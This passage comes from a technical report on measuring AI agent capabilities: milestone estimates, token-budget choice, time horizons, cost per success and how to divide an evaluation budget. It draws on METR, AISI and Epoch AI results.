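$$P(\text{success})=p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_n,$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of passing milestone $i$ after passing the ones before it.

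*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a longer account by the same researchers, gives an example of a task with two milestones, each of which the agent passes 5% of the time. The success rate for the whole task is 1 in 400, so 100 complete runs have a 78% chance of producing no successes. About 95 of those runs fail at the first milestone and provide no information about the second. Testing each milestone 100 times takes roughly the same amount of compute, since each test covers only part of the task, and it almost always produces some successes at both. The resulting estimate of the whole-task success rate has about 9.5 times lower variance than the estimate from complete runs.

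Højmark and colleagues tried the method on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, using GPT-4o and, for some easier tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tasks were highly sequential, which should favour the method. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. The table shows five of the tasks, with estimates from DeepMind's expert-help method, described below, for comparison. The actual success rate is the share of complete runs that ended with the right answer.

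| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and run a program, then edit it again | 2 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 31.7% | 1.7% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 5 | 39.2% | 0.4% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 2 | 55.6% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 8 | 95.2% | 0.4% | 96% |
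| Average of all ten tasks | | 44% | 3% | 58% |

The milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks, and on seven the actual success rate was outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. When the researchers counted a complete run as successful only if it also submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the average success rate was 46%, close to the estimate of 44%, and only one task's rate was outside the interval. The multiplication therefore worked fairly well, and the estimates were too low mainly because agents also succeeded in ways that the milestones didn't allow for.

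Splitting a task into milestones suits tasks with steps that must be done in a fixed order, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and then generate an address. In other tasks, agents can depart from the milestones. One agent solved a problem about a marathon runner using marathons per hour, although the milestones expected kilometres per hour. Agents sometimes guessed an intermediate answer or solved a stage without submitting it. In one of DeepMind's own tasks, the milestones put signing up for an online service before installing a piece of software, but an agent could do these in either order.

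Nine of the ten tasks had actual success rates of at least 25%, so an evaluator could have measured them with ordinary repeated runs. Only the program-editing task had a success rate low enough to need milestones, and its estimate depended heavily on the work the second stage started from. Seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven produced poor-quality work. The overall estimate was 0.1% when the second stage started from that work and 4.3% when it started from a human-written solution.

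Højmark and colleagues compared both figures with a success rate of 1%, but that rate came from 100 complete runs, only one of which passed every milestone. One success is too few to tell which estimate was closer. Three of these runs reached the right final answer, which would be very unlikely if the success rate were only 0.1%.

### Measuring how much help a run needs

If an agent never passes one of the milestones, the product of its milestone success rates is zero. DeepMind's next fallback for such a milestone was to have a human expert guide the agent and to estimate the success rate from the amount of guidance. Each time the agent had to act, the model wrote several possible continuations, software sorted them from most to least probable, and the expert picked the first one that seemed likely to make progress.

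Choosing the $i$-th continuation counts as $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of help. Converting bits to probabilities gives

$$P(\text{success})\approx\prod_{j}\frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)},$$

where $i_j$ is the position of the expert's choice at step $j$. The first continuation multiplies the estimate by 1/2, the second by 1/6 and the third by 1/12.

Even when the expert always accepts the model's first suggestion, the estimate halves at every step. The number-doubling task has eight such steps, so the estimate is $1/2^8$, or 0.4%, as in the table, but GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 96% of the time. Across the ten tasks, Højmark and colleagues found little relationship between the estimates and the actual success rates.

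A different conversion formula wouldn't fix this, because two tasks can have the same score but very different success rates. For example, an evaluator could add trivial steps, such as printing a line of text, to an easy task until it needed as many bits of help as a hard one. The method also needs an expert at every step, and experts may choose differently. It can still uncover behaviour that the agent rarely shows by itself, which may help an evaluator who doesn't need a probability.

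DeepMind's last fallback was to calculate how likely the model was to write a particular human-made solution word for word. That probability is a lower bound on the model's chance of solving the task, because the model could solve it in many other ways. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* warns that the bound may be many orders of magnitude below the true chance.

### How much a record of failures can rule out

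*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines how well milestone tests can support a claim of safety when the agent fails all of them. In its example, a task has four milestones, and the agent fails all ten tests of each. At 97.5% confidence, these 40 failures can't rule out a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone, because $(1-0.088)^{40}$ is about 0.025. An agent with that rate would pass all four in a row only 0.006% of the time.

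A deployed agent may try many times, however, and its chance of finishing depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. The paper calculates how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the limit is 169 attempts, or 185 with a more precise computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the limit is 10.

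An agent working through one long run usually keeps its files and earlier results, so it is probably closer to the second case. That case also requires more testing. When successes are rare, guaranteeing safety over ten times as many attempts takes about ten times as many failed tests if the agent keeps its progress, but only about 1.8 times as many for a four-milestone task if it starts over after each failure.

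These limits assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, an assumption that caused problems in Højmark and colleagues' experiments. They also assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than in the tests, whatever happened earlier in the run.

The second assumption can fail even if the average success rates are right. Suppose an agent chooses a good approach in 10% of runs, and passes both milestones of a task in those runs and neither in the rest. Testing each milestone in separate runs gives a success rate of 10% for each, and multiplying them gives 1%. But the agent completes the task in 10% of runs, because a run that passes the first milestone always passes the second.

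### Scores that improve by small amounts

Some tasks have a continuous score, so an agent can make measurable progress without reaching a pass mark. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The agents started from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and tried to improve on it. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including the agent's experiments.

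A pass mark of a 5% improvement would have given every model a score of zero, but METR could distinguish between them with a continuous score. The gains of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rose roughly log-linearly as spending increased into the thousands of dollars. On retesting, Opus 4.8's final solution was about 1.5% faster than the starting point and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their solutions. Training times vary by chance, and an agent that keeps its best result tends to keep a lucky measurement. Suppose none of an agent's changes helps, and each measured time has a standard error of 0.3%. On average, the best of 10 measurements will look 0.46% faster than the starting point, the best of 100 will look 0.75% faster, and the best of 1,000 will look 0.97% faster. Chance alone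 can therefore make performance appear to improve steadily with a larger budget.

GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, so this effect could be large. METR did at least 40 reruns of every solution presented as progress and of the three best intermediate solutions from each $500 of spending. Evaluators who forecast from continuous scores need to retest solutions this way before fitting a curve.

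Some of the real gains also had limited value. One change, for example, stopped training as soon as a measurement reached the target. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' ideas good enough to accept, but those ideas produced only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

### Why an agent can lead at first and then fall behind

METR uses the NanoGPT results to compare agents with people. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the dollar amount $x$ at which the agent's improvement, $A(x)$, would equal human researchers' improvement, $H(x)$.

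To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors and used a language model to assess the effort behind past contributions. The model's estimates were lower than the contributors', but after METR adjusted them, both sources suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. Based on that figure, the expenditure horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and zero for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1.

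At $3,300, Opus 4.8 and the human researchers would each have achieved an improvement of about 1.3%. With $10,000, researchers working at the same rate would have achieved 4%, while Opus 4.8's run ended with about 1.5%. A small-budget comparison can therefore favour the agent even though people would do much better with a larger budget. METR says agents showed the same pattern in earlier studies of machine-learning research.

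METR explains this with an "apple-picking" model, in which agents can find only certain types of improvement. They quickly find the easy ones and then have little left to do. On NanoGPT, the agents mostly adjusted existing settings, while people more often changed the design of the model or the software that trains it. People's rate of progress stayed roughly constant as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. A second agent run wouldn't double the gain, because it would find many of the same improvements.

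The crossing point is uncertain because it depends on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement cost people $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120. If it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. That is more than METR spent on any run, so the figure depends on an assumption about what the agent would have done with a larger budget. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. A more efficient setup could make the agent's early gains cheaper, but METR thinks it would be unlikely to raise the maximum improvement.

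Agents keep up with people on some expensive tasks. The research group Epoch AI reports in *MirrorCode* that Claude Opus 4.7 almost perfectly rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, even two 40-hour weeks would cost $12,000.

### When a successful run costs more than the usual test

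Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, simulates a well-defended company network, and AISI didn't deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

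*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median of $168 and 15.4 hours. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median of $429 and 42.6 hours.

If that was also its cheapest run, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored 0 out of 12 with a cap of $40. GPT-5.6 Sol would have had the same score, even though Astra always succeeds with enough money and Sol never succeeded. With a cap of $168, Astra would have scored about 50%.

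Progress on an easier range wouldn't have been enough to predict the result either. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol almost completed The Last Ones, but that progress didn't carry over to a network with stronger security and no planted route.

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, raises the same problem in software engineering. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, though it can run the original and read its documentation. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, an average of 34% of which are hidden from the agent. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes.

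Under that rule, even the best versions of gotree count as failures, because they passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The share of tests passed is more informative here, but it can make an agent look closer to finishing than it is. If each of 2,001 tests had an independent 99.9% chance of passing, an agent would pass all of them only 13.5% of the time. Real tests aren't independent, since one bug can cause many failures, so an evaluator can't use this calculation to convert the share of tests passed into the chance of passing them all.

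According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 had the highest MirrorCode score, at 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks. Models may have solved some programs from memory, because the programs are public and their source code was probably in the training data. However, agents also solved programs for which Epoch AI found no sign of memorisation, and failed on some they appeared to have memorised.

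Epoch AI notes that many software tests allow only $1 to $10 per run. Even $10 is about 4% of what it cost to run Opus 4.7 on gotree. In the original MirrorCode study, most runs could use up to 1 billion tokens, with no time limit, and one run on a large program took 19 days and cost $2,600. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per run but stops each run after seven days, so it would have cut off the 19-day run.

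## Choosing the smallest informative budget

A $10 budget would have been too small to show that Opus 4.7 could rebuild gotree. Giving every task a billion tokens would avoid that mistake, but much of the extra money would go to runs that had stopped making progress. Evaluators have four main ways to choose a budget in between. They can raise it until the score curve is flat, raise it until the agent stops solving new tasks, pick the budget with the lowest cost per success, or set it according to how long each task takes a person.

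These rules can lead to very different budgets. In the ten-run example from the start of the report, a budget of 0.2 million tokens uses the fewest tokens per success, but the score is still rising at 30 million.

### Raising the budget until the curve is flat

METR (2026) calls the result of this rule the score at the "practical plateau", and notes that this score isn't well defined if the curve never flattens. An evaluator can apply the rule with the plateau test from McFadyen and colleagues, which doubles the cap until the slope over the last doubling is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose an agent scores 38% at 5 million tokens and 40% at 10 million. The slope is $2/\log_{10}2$, or 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so 10 million tokens is too small a budget.

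A threshold of 1 point per tenfold increase in budget is equivalent to 0.3 points per doubling. With 500 runs, one success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 0.7 points per tenfold increase, and two give 1.3, so a single run can decide whether the curve counts as flat. Even with no late successes, the 95% upper limit on the slope is about 2 points. An evaluator would need about 1,000 independent runs without a late success to show that the slope is below 1.

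The table shows which models were still improving at the cap by this test.

| Benchmark | Cap (tokens) | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | 50 million | All 10 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | All 6 |
| The Last Ones | 100 million | 3 of 5 |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | Most of the 4 newer models, but not the 2 oldest |
| HLE | 5 million | 1 of 6 without feedback, 2 of 6 with it |
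| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in both conditions, Opus 4.5 only without feedback, Opus 4.6 only with it |
| HealthBench | 10 million | None of 6 |

The SWE-Bench Pro results look haphazard, probably because the average slope near the cap was about 1, which is the threshold. With 500 runs per model in each condition, one or two late successes were enough to move a model across it. FrontierMath had only 60 runs per model in each condition, so a single late success gives a slope of 5.5.

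A flat curve also doesn't show why the agent stopped improving. On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both plateaued. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 plateaued because it lacked the ability to get further, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps.

Checking how unsuccessful runs ended can be more informative than the slope. If the agent gave up or the software stopped it for repeating itself, a larger cap would have changed nothing. In the runs with feedback, the share that reached the cap without a correct answer was 13.2% on TerminalBench, 5.0% on FrontierMath, 4.2% on HLE and 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. A larger cap could therefore have raised TerminalBench scores by at most 13.2 points and SWE-Bench Pro scores by at most 0.3, assuming the agents otherwise behaved the same way. To raise the same models' SWE-Bench Pro scores by more than that,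 an evaluator would have to change the scaffold or the stopping rule.

METR used a version of the flat-curve rule when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks. It allowed 32 million tokens per run, its highest budget at the time, partly because the setup used more tokens per action than usual. The model's performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, so METR concluded that a larger budget was unlikely to help.

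Some models' curves in that comparison rose again just before the cap, because the scaffold reminded agents to submit their solutions when they were nearly out of tokens. An evaluator looking only at the slope could mistake this for steady progress and double the budget. The reminder would then come later, and the curve would rise just before the new cap instead.

The opposite mistake is to stop on a flat stretch in the middle of a curve. In the ten-run example, the score doesn't change between 7 and 30 million tokens, so even an evaluator who waited for two doublings of the budget without improvement before stopping could miss the sixth success.

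### Raising the budget until reach stops rising

An average score can keep rising because the agent becomes more reliable at tasks it can already solve. AISI is therefore working to define minimum informative budgets by checking whether reach has stopped rising. It hasn't published a threshold or a required number of repeats, so evaluators who use the rule have to choose their own.

McFadyen and colleagues define reach at budget $B$ as the share of tasks that at least two runs have solved by that budget. The table shows an invented example with 20 tasks and five runs per task.

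| Budget per run | Successful runs (of 100) | Tasks solved at least twice (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 34 | 9 |
| 10 million | 40 | 11 |
| 20 million | 44 | 11 |
| 40 million | 47 | 11 |

Between 20 and 40 million tokens, the success rate still rises by 10 points per tenfold increase, so an evaluator following the flat-curve rule would keep raising the budget. Reach, however, stops rising at 10 million tokens. That budget is enough to find out which tasks the agent can do but too small to measure how reliably it does them, since seven runs that fail at 10 million tokens succeed by 40 million.

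Requiring two successes before counting a task as solved can hide real progress. Suppose three tasks become solvable only between 20 and 40 million tokens, and each run on them has a 30% chance of success. With five runs per task, each task has a 47% chance of being solved at least twice. There is a 15% chance that none of the three is, which would make reach appear to have stopped rising. The chance that all 15 runs fail is only 0.5%. If a task has its first success late in the budget, the evaluator should therefore test that task further before deciding that reach is flat.

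Reach also depends on which tasks are in the test. It can stop rising because the agent has solved everything, or because no task needs a budget in the range the evaluator has tried. If AISI had left out the 8% of its cyber tasks that needed at least 10 million tokens, a budget of 10 million would have looked sufficient.

### Finding the lowest cost per success

Irregular proposed judging whether a cyberattack is economically feasible by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. AISI suggests calculating this at several budgets and looking for the budget where it is lowest.

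Suppose an agent attempts one task ten times. Six runs succeed, after 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 14 million tokens, and four never succeed.

| Budget per run | Successes | Total tokens used | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million tokens | 1 | 80 million | 80 million |
| 10 million | 3 | 97 million | 32 million |
| 12 million | 5 | 110 million | 22 million |
| 14 million | 6 | 120 million | 20 million |
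| 50 million | 6 | 264 million | 44 million |

At small budgets, the agent spends tokens on many runs that stop just short of success. Raising the budget from 12 to 14 million tokens uses 10 million more tokens in total and produces one more success, far fewer than the average of 22 million tokens per success so far. Beyond 14 million, the extra tokens go only to runs that never succeed. According to AISI, the agent in such runs may have made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path, or met a problem it can't solve with any budget.

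AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise on selected difficult challenges. On a mixture of easy and hard tasks, the lowest number of tokens per success may reflect only the easiest tasks. In the earlier ten-run example, a budget of 0.2 million tokens gives one success for every 2 million tokens used, and a budget of 50 million gives one for every 40 million. The small budget uses about one-twentieth as many tokens per success, but the agent scores 10% instead of 60%.

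The budget that uses the fewest tokens per success therefore doesn't show the limit of what an agent can do. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The smaller budget uses about 40 million tokens per success, and the larger one between 117 and 167 million. A criminal group choosing among many equally good targets might prefer the smaller budget. A government trying to break into one particular network might accept using three or four times as many tokens per success, especially if short runs never work against that network.

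*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related measure, the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. The paper found that common techniques that use more compute at test time typically increase the cost per correct answer. An evaluator who minimised that cost would usually leave those techniques out, even where they improved the score.

The rule also works only if some runs succeed. If every run fails, the cost per success is infinite, and the calculation doesn't show whether a larger budget would help. With only one or two successes, the apparent minimum may be due to chance.

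If all token prices fall by the same factor over time, the lowest point stays at the same number of tokens. But AISI points out that lower prices make large budgets affordable to more people, so an evaluator concerned about future misuse may need to test well beyond today's most economical budget.

### Scaling the budget to human task length

An evaluator can give longer tasks larger budgets instead of giving every task the same one. AISI examined how the number of tokens an agent needs depends on how long the task would take a skilled person. For each of 211 of METR's software-engineering tasks and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks, it recorded the lowest number of tokens that any tested agent had needed to succeed. The data came from 20 models on METR's tasks and 11 on AISI's.

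Tasks that take humans longer needed more tokens even in these lowest-token successful runs. AISI takes this as evidence that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens, so wasted tokens don't fully explain the relationship. It describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens are proportional to human time raised to that power, a task that takes humans ten times as long needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

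AISI's own examples imply a steeper relationship. It says that a task a person could finish in a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and week-long work takes billions. From one minute to a 40-hour week, human time increases 2,400-fold. If the token requirement increases from 1,000 to 1 billion, the exponent is

$$\frac{\log_{10}(1{,}000{,}000)}{\log_{10}(2{,}400)}\approx 1.78.$$

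AISI may have fitted human time as a power of tokens, instead of tokens as a power of human time. The exponent for tokens would then be between 1.0 and 1.43, which is closer to the examples but still too low. AISI's note doesn't specify which variable the exponent applies to.

The difference matters for long tasks. The table shows the budgets implied by each exponent if an hour-long task needs 2 million tokens.

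| Exponent for tokens | 8-hour task | 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9 million tokens | 26 million |
| 1.0 | 16 million | 80 million |
| 1.43 | 39 million | 390 million |
| 1.78 | 80 million | 1.4 billion |

The Last Ones gives a rough check, since it takes an expert about 20 hours and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If an hour-long task takes 2 million tokens, an exponent of 1.0 predicts 40 million for The Last Ones, and an exponent of 1.78 predicts about 410 million. This one task fits the lower exponents better, but the comparison depends on the assumed 2 million.

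An evaluator can avoid choosing an exponent by using tasks of similar length for which token use is known. The budget should then be several times the smallest number of tokens recorded for a success, because most agents will need more than the most efficient model used in its luckiest run.

Even so, the rule can set the budget too low. AISI's data include only tasks that some agent solved within its limit. This excludes long tasks that need a higher limit, so the true relationship may be steeper than the fitted one. Variation around the trend is also large, and AISI has tested the trend only in cyber and software engineering.

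Human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty as well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times can also be wrong. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others.

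### How the budget changes a time horizon

Longer tasks usually need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. This particularly affects the time horizon, a common measure of AI progress. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it has an 80% chance of success. Evaluators estimate it by testing the model on tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve of success against length.

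AISI found that raising the budget on its capture-the-flag tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon at the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's time horizon rose from around 40 minutes to 4 hours.

The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so for models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Suppose horizons double every 4.7 months at the small budget, which was AISI's estimate for a longer period. With a 60% steeper trend, they would double about every 2.9 months. Over a year, horizons would grow about 17-fold instead of 6-fold.

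The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI's longest capture-the-flag task takes an estimated 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. METR similarly warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current software tasks. The choice of curve also matters. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives could increase recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, which is still much less than the sevenfold increase AISI found from raising the budget.

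The increase is also relevant to the puzzle about AISI's exponent. If tokens were the only limit on these models, a sevenfold longer horizon from 20 times as many tokens would imply an exponent of about 1.5. But models also fail long tasks for other reasons, which would slow the horizon's growth and make the implied exponent too high.

### The case for keeping a low cap

AISI knows that a cap of 2.5 million tokens understates what current models can do, but has kept it for tracking progress, partly so that results stay comparable. If AISI had tested early models with 2.5 million tokens and later ones with 50 million, it couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the models.

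The other reason is that the tasks have become too easy. An evaluator can find the task length at which success falls to 80% only if the model sometimes fails. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every run. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and without the cap it also solved the sixth every time. AISI says that without a cap, success rates are too high to calculate time horizons.

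A low cap keeps the test useful but changes what it measures. If two models can eventually solve the same tasks, the one that needs fewer tokens will have the longer horizon under the cap. This horizon is a reasonable measure of progress as long as the evaluator reports the cap with it. For example, AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks like AISI's that take an expert 16 minutes.

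An evaluator who can run longer evaluations can get both figures by setting a high cap and also recording the score at 2.5 million tokens. The low-budget figure would be slightly less comparable with older ones if agents knew about the larger budget and planned for it. Longer tasks would also solve saturation, but the evaluator would have to retest older models on them to keep the trend comparable.

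### Why one study found plateaus everywhere

AISI's rising curves seem to conflict with a study published a month later. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examined whether heavy use of test-time compute could undermine proposed limits on training compute. It found that performance plateaued beyond a certain number of tokens in every release period it covered.

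The data came from four question-answering tests: AIME 2025, HLE, the GPQA Diamond science questions and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by how many tokens the model wrote, then averaged the ten highest scores in each band. Ruiloba Portilla repeated this for each half-year of model releases to look for changes over time.

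These averages don't show what happens when one model gets a larger budget, because each band contains different models. A model may write a lot because it is inefficient, and a group of such models can score poorly even if each would improve with more tokens.

Averaging the top ten can also create a plateau by itself. In the comparison over time, some bands may contain as few as four results. Suppose scores in every band are spread evenly between 30% and 90%. The ten best results in a band of 50 would average about 84%, while a band of five would average about 60% because all five would be included. If the bands with the most tokens had few results, the curve would fall at the end even though tokens had no effect on scores.

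Ruiloba Portilla compares two models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at different reasoning settings. Both usually scored higher when they used more tokens. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. The study calculated these gains from only two settings per model, so it can't show whether scores eventually level off as token use increases.

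Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Ruiloba Portilla emphasises diminishing returns, meaning that each additional token adds less than the one before. AISI's log-linear curves also have diminishing returns, since each equal gain needs twice as many tokens as the last. Only a plateau would conflict with AISI's curves.

The two bodies of evidence partly agree where they overlap. McFadyen and colleagues also found that five of six models plateaued on HLE without feedback. The clearest continued gains were on hacking and command-line tasks, where agents can try something, see what happens and correct it. AISI suggests that this ability to check work may be why more compute helps. Ruiloba Portilla didn't include such tasks in the comparisons over time, and acknowledges that the data are sparse and mostly cover science, mathematics and other questions with checkable answers.

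Even in Ruiloba Portilla's data, newer models generally reached their highest scores at larger token counts, except on the long-document test. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Some models improve with more computing only up to the most they used on any one task in training, while some recent models keep improving beyond that point. Tillman believes the ability to keep improving is newer and that AI companies are still developing it. If so, a budget that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for its successor.

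### A procedure for choosing the budget

The right rule depends on what the evaluator wants to learn, but the first steps are the same for most purposes.

1. **Set a starting cap from human task length.** Use several times the tokens of the cheapest known success on tasks of similar length. If there are no comparable tasks, start with the largest affordable budget on a few tasks to find the right scale.
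2. **Make a small number of runs and record how each one ended.** If many unsuccessful runs reached the cap, raise it. If nearly all ended for other reasons, look for problems in the scaffold or stopping rules first.
3. **Apply the rule that fits the purpose,** as in the table below.
4. **If the money runs out first, report the result as a lower bound.** Include the cap, the slope over the last doubling and the share of runs that reached the cap without succeeding.

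| Purpose | How to set the budget | Main result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a well-funded user could make the agent do a task at all | Double it until reach stops rising and no task has its first success in the last doubling | Reach at the largest budget tested |
| Measure the average success rate with ample computing | Double it until the upper confidence limit on the slope is acceptably low | Score and slope at the cap |
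| Estimate what a success would cost an attacker or a customer | Find the lowest cost per success for each task separately | That cost, with the success rate at the same budget |
| Track progress across many models | Keep one cap for all models, and add results at a much higher cap where possible | Score or time horizon at each cap |

The evaluator should set the acceptable slope in advance, based on how large an error would matter. A few hundred runs are too few to confirm that the slope is within 1 point per tenfold increase, so a limit of 3 or 5 points may be more realistic.

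More repeats can't make up for a cap that is too small. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimated score is precise or stable enough. If an agent needs 30 million tokens and the cap is 2.5 million, the tool may give an accurate estimate of a nearly zero success rate at that cap, but this doesn't show whether the agent can do the task. The evaluator should choose the cap before using such a tool and check it again for each new model.

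## Dividing a fixed evaluation budget between tasks, repeats and run length

Once an evaluator has chosen a cap for each run, the cost of the whole evaluation is

$$\text{total cost}=\text{tasks}\times\text{repeats per task}\times\text{average spending per run}.$$

With a fixed budget, longer runs mean fewer tasks or fewer repeats. The best division depends on what the evaluator wants to know and which runs use most of the money.

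### What evaluations cost

AISI paid about $10 per run on average. Irregular's 1,000-turn runs averaged under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, with a few of the hardest costing almost $100.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests many agents under the same conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per run. HAL tested each combination of model and benchmark only once. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight repeats would cost about $320,000. It also estimates that testing one agent on PaperBench's 20 papers costs about $9,500, or $475 per paper, including $66 for grading.

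By late 2026, a single hard task could use up a whole evaluation budget. At the median costs Constantin reports, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would come to about $2,000, and GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs to about $4,700.

Costs also vary greatly between agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that HAL's cost per task on one set of software bugs ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and scaffold. More expensive agents aren't always better. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another 42% for $171. An evaluator should therefore make a few trial runs with the actual agent before dividing the budget.

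*How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) describes a study in which agentic coding tasks used about 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary conversations about code, mainly because agents read much more text.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. At that rate, a result that costs $5,000 today would cost about $385 in a year. Evaluators might not spend less, though, because newer models need harder tasks and can use longer runs.

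### What tasks, repeats and longer runs add

Extra tasks make the average score represent a wider range of work, and extra repeats show how reliably the agent does each task. Longer runs can let the agent complete tasks that it never completes in short runs.

Suppose the evaluator picks $N$ tasks at random from a large collection and makes $n$ runs of each. Let $p$ be the agent's success rate on a task at the chosen cap. The variance of the measured average is

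$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nn},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of $p$ between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, which measures how much the result varies between runs of the same task. Repeats reduce only the second term, while extra tasks reduce both.

The table compares three ways of making 500 runs if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

| Design | Standard error for the whole collection | Standard error for the chosen tasks only |
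|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 25 runs each | 6.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 3.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |

If every run costs the same, running new tasks estimates the average score at least as well as repeating old ones. But with only one run per task, an evaluator can't tell whether an agent that scores 50% always solves the same half of the tasks or solves each task half the time. Many evaluators also don't have 500 suitable tasks.

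None of these standard errors accounts for tasks that the agent could solve only with a larger budget per run.

### Savings that need no forecast

A run that succeeds can stop, so only unfinished runs use the full budget. In the earlier ten-run example, the six successes used 41.6 million tokens in total, and the four failures used 200 million. The ten runs therefore used 241.6 million tokens, less than half of the 500 million that the caps allow, and the failures accounted for 83% of the tokens used.

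To get this saving, the scaffold has to end each run at its first correct answer. Even in a test without feedback, it can check every submission without telling the agent the result. Stopping early doesn't change the score curve, which already counts a success from the first correct answer. The evaluator loses only the chance to see whether the agent would later have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

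An evaluator can also start with a low cap, save the unfinished runs and resume them later. The table shows how much budget this uses in the ten-run example, and how much would be used if the unfinished runs were started again from the beginning and went the same way.

| Stage | Unfinished runs at the start | Tokens if resumed | Tokens if restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 million tokens | 10 | 8.6 million | 8.6 million |
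| Up to 10 million | 7 | 53 million | 60 million |
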